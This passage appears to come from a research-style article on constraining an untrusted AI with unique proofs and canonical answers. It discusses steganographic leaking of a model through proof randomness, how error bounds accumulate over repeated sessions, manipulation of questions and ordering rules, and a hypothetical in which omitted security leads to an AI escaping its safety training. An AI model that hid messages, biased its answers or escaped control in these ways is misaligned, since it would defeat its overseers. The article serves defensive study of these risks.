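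One of their applications resembles the case of an untrusted AI. A server answers queries with a trained model and proves that each answer came from that model. A virus that infects the server could use the random choices in those proofs to leak the model bit by bit. With unique proofs, the virus has no such choices, provided the set-up took place before the infection.

The prover can still send hidden messages during the set-up. Lepinski and colleagues consider this harmless, because the prover doesn't yet know the statements it will prove and so has nothing to reveal about them. That reasoning works better for an auctioneer than for an AI, whose hidden message could be about anything. Someone trustworthy would therefore have to carry out the set-up before the AI took over as prover.

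Quach, Tyner and Wichs (2025), in *Unique NIZKs and Steganography Detection*, repaired a gap in the 2005 argument and built single-message proofs of this kind from a different, widely used assumption, that linear equations with small errors are hard to solve. They also showed that dropping either the set-up or the restriction to statements with one certificate would require much stronger cryptography. Unlike canonical soundness, which covers all provers, their guarantee covers only those with limited computing power.

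These methods work on formal proofs, where one can count the valid messages, but nobody has a comparable count for explanations in ordinary language. *Information Theory and Cryptography*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists bounding what an AI system can hide in such text as an open problem.

### Errors that add up over many sessions

Each session ends with an answer other than s(x), valid or not, with probability at most δ over the verifier's coins. If the verifier flips fresh coins each time, the probability that this happens at least once in m sessions is at most mδ. This is true even if the prover uses everything it learned in earlier sessions, because the bound for each session holds against every strategy.

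The definition allows δ = 1/3, which is useless for a series of questions, since twenty sessions would then give a bound above 6. A majority vote over k runs in a row brings δ down to at most (8/9)^(k/2):

| Runs per session | Error per session (at most) | Over 20 sessions | Over a million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 101 | 1 in 380 | 1 in 19 | no guarantee |
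| 501 | 1.5 × 10^(−13) | 3 × 10^(−12) | 1.5 × 10^(−7) |
| 1,001 | 2.5 × 10^(−26) | 5 × 10^(−25) | 2.5 × 10^(−20) |

Going from twenty sessions to a million at the same overall risk takes fewer than 200 extra runs per session. In general, according to *Some Facets of Complexity Theory and Cryptography*, the error can be as small as 2^(−p(n)) for any fixed polynomial p of the input's length n. A few proofs, such as the one for linear programming, have no error because their verifiers use no randomness.

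Each retry counts as a session. Suppose a prover tries to hide a symmetry in the isomorphism protocol, where a twenty-round proof fails to catch it about once in a million times. If the user starts again after every rejection, the prover has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 2^20 attempts. With sixty rounds per proof, its chance over a million attempts is about one in a trillion. The user therefore needs both a limit on retries and a small δ.

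All of this assumes that the AI can't predict the verifier's coins. If the verifier takes them from a generator like Dual_EC_DRBG, a prover that knows the generator's secret number can prepare for every challenge, so repetition doesn't help. It doesn't help against a bug in the verifier either, since every run contains the same bug.

### Whoever writes the question

The person who writes the question and the ordering rule can choose the canonical answer, but the prover can't. In the two-squares example, each of the eight isomorphisms is the canonical answer under some order of the vertices.

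Cryptographers have tested how much choice an innocent-looking rule can leave to the person who writes it. Some standards define an elliptic curve, a mathematical object used in many encryption systems, by a public recipe. The recipe scrambles a familiar constant with a hash function and takes the first suitable result. Anyone can repeat it, which is supposed to show that nobody picked the curve. The BADA55 Research Team generated about 2^20 curves with recipes of this kind. Several had the string BADA55 in the hexadecimal digits of a number that defines the curve, which happens by chance about once in 2^17 curves. The recipe for one of them started from cos(1). When Johannes Merkle objected that π and e were far more prominent constants, the team produced another BADA55 curve with a recipe that started from e.

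The string does no harm and stands in for a weakness that only the curve's author knows. Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2014), in *How to manipulate curve standards*, the paper behind the demonstration, analyse what it costs to break such encryption when an attacker has chosen the standard curve. *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (2016) puts the effect in a formula. If a weakness has probability ε in a single curve, and someone can pick from N independent ones, the probability that a weak curve is available is

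1 − (1 − ε)^N,

which is about Nε when Nε is small.

The same formula applies to an authority that publishes parameters for everyone. Suppose one valid pair in a million is weak. If the authority also writes the rule that selects the canonical pair, and 2^20 rules would look equally natural to the public, its chance of getting a weak canonical pair rises from one in a million to 65%.

An AI that helps write the question has the same opportunity. If its user would accept any of a thousand wordings, it has about ten bits of choice before the protocol begins. People will be tempted to ask for this help, since *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* names the lack of mathematical definitions for the questions people care about as the main obstacle to using the protocol. The ordering rule needs as much care as the question. The shortest proof of a theorem depends on the formal language, and adding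 one lemma to the language's library can change which proof is shortest.

Mistakes in a formal question can do damage even when nobody intends them. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a Lean version of a problem by Paul Erdős. In Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion among Lean users, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard wrote that someone had to confirm that the formal statement was correct before anyone got excited. Erdős had posed the problem in three papers and left out a key condition in two of them. Without it, the problem follows from a known theorem, and Aristotle solved this easier version.

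Another discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), from that October, concerns a formal proof thousands of lines long, nearly all of it written by ChatGPT. The mathematicians who published it weren't worried that they had proved the wrong theorem, because the statement was already in Formal Conjectures, a collection kept by Google DeepMind. An AI can't manipulate a statement that other people wrote before it started, but the statement can still be wrong. Buzzard's doubts were also about a DeepMind formalization.

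Public random numbers could set the ordering rule after the question is fixed, so that no one chooses the rule. Someone would then have to ensure that nobody can influence the numbers. *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* warns how embarrassing it would be for a standards agency to derive curves from Bitcoin data and later learn that an attacker could have manipulated the data.

### Harmful answers that nobody picked

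Even if nobody has tampered with the question or the rule, the first answer in the order may be a bad one. Gwern made a version of this objection in a 2024 comment on *How to safely use an optimizer*. He distinguished sins of commission, in which an AI plants a flaw, from sins of omission, in which it leaves out something that nobody asked for, and he considered omissions at least as dangerous.

In his example, a user asks an AI dozens of times for a plan to cure cancer, gets nearly the same plan each time and finds nothing suspicious. All the plans rely on databases, and none mentions changing the default passwords. Within hours of the launch, strangers find the databases and copy the backups. By the next day the AI model is on the internet without its safety training, and thousands of people are downloading it. The AI knew that people often forget to change default passwords, but the passwords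 had nothing to do with curing cancer. Getting nearly the same plan every time did not protect the user, and a canonical plan could have had the same gap.

Gwern argued that insecurity is the normal state of computer systems, since there are vastly more ways to build an insecure system than a secure one. Fischer mostly accepted the distinction but still thought it "extremely useful" to remove planted flaws. That would leave defence against people and accidents, which he expected to be much easier than defence against a superintelligence. In the example, the user could keep the AI's computer off the internet and carry out the plan on a different one. Gwern replied that people had connected language models to the internet anyway. Fischer agreed and said his method didn't solve that coordination problem.

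Fischer also limited his claim to modest goals. His method is safe only if most satisfactory answers reach the goal without a dangerous intermediate step, such as freeing the AI. A request for 10^30 paperclips would not meet this condition. Another commenter doubted that any plan big enough to change the course of the world would meet it, because most such plans involve technology that could also be used to take over the world.

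The disagreement is about what share of valid answers are harmful. If it is one in a billion, an AI with a free choice can still find a harmful answer, while a rule that has nothing to do with the harm will select one about once in a billion questions. If nine in ten valid plans are insecure, the rule will select an insecure one nine times in ten. Fischer expected flaws that have to be designed, such as a backdoor that works only in combination with a particular compiler bug, to be very rare among all the valid versions of a program. Canonical answers therefore help most against flaws of this kind. They help least against omissions that most valid answers share.

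Common ordering rules can also favour harmful answers. The shortest valid plan tends to leave out precautions, because every precaution adds length and the question didn't require any. Fischer's own remedy, which accepts only valid answers that pass a random test, doesn't favour short or simple answers, but it also fails when most valid answers are harmful.

An answer can also be harmless but poor. For example, the first valid school timetable in dictionary order may well give every early lesson to the teacher at the top of the list. The school could ask for the first timetable among those that share the early lessons most evenly, but it would then need a proof that no valid timetable shares them more evenly.

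Another comment under Fischer's post discussed answers that people aren't ready for, like giving James Watt a nuclear power plant without mentioning radioactivity. The commenter suggested that people should understand a design before they use it, and thought this should work as long as nobody has designed it to deceive them.
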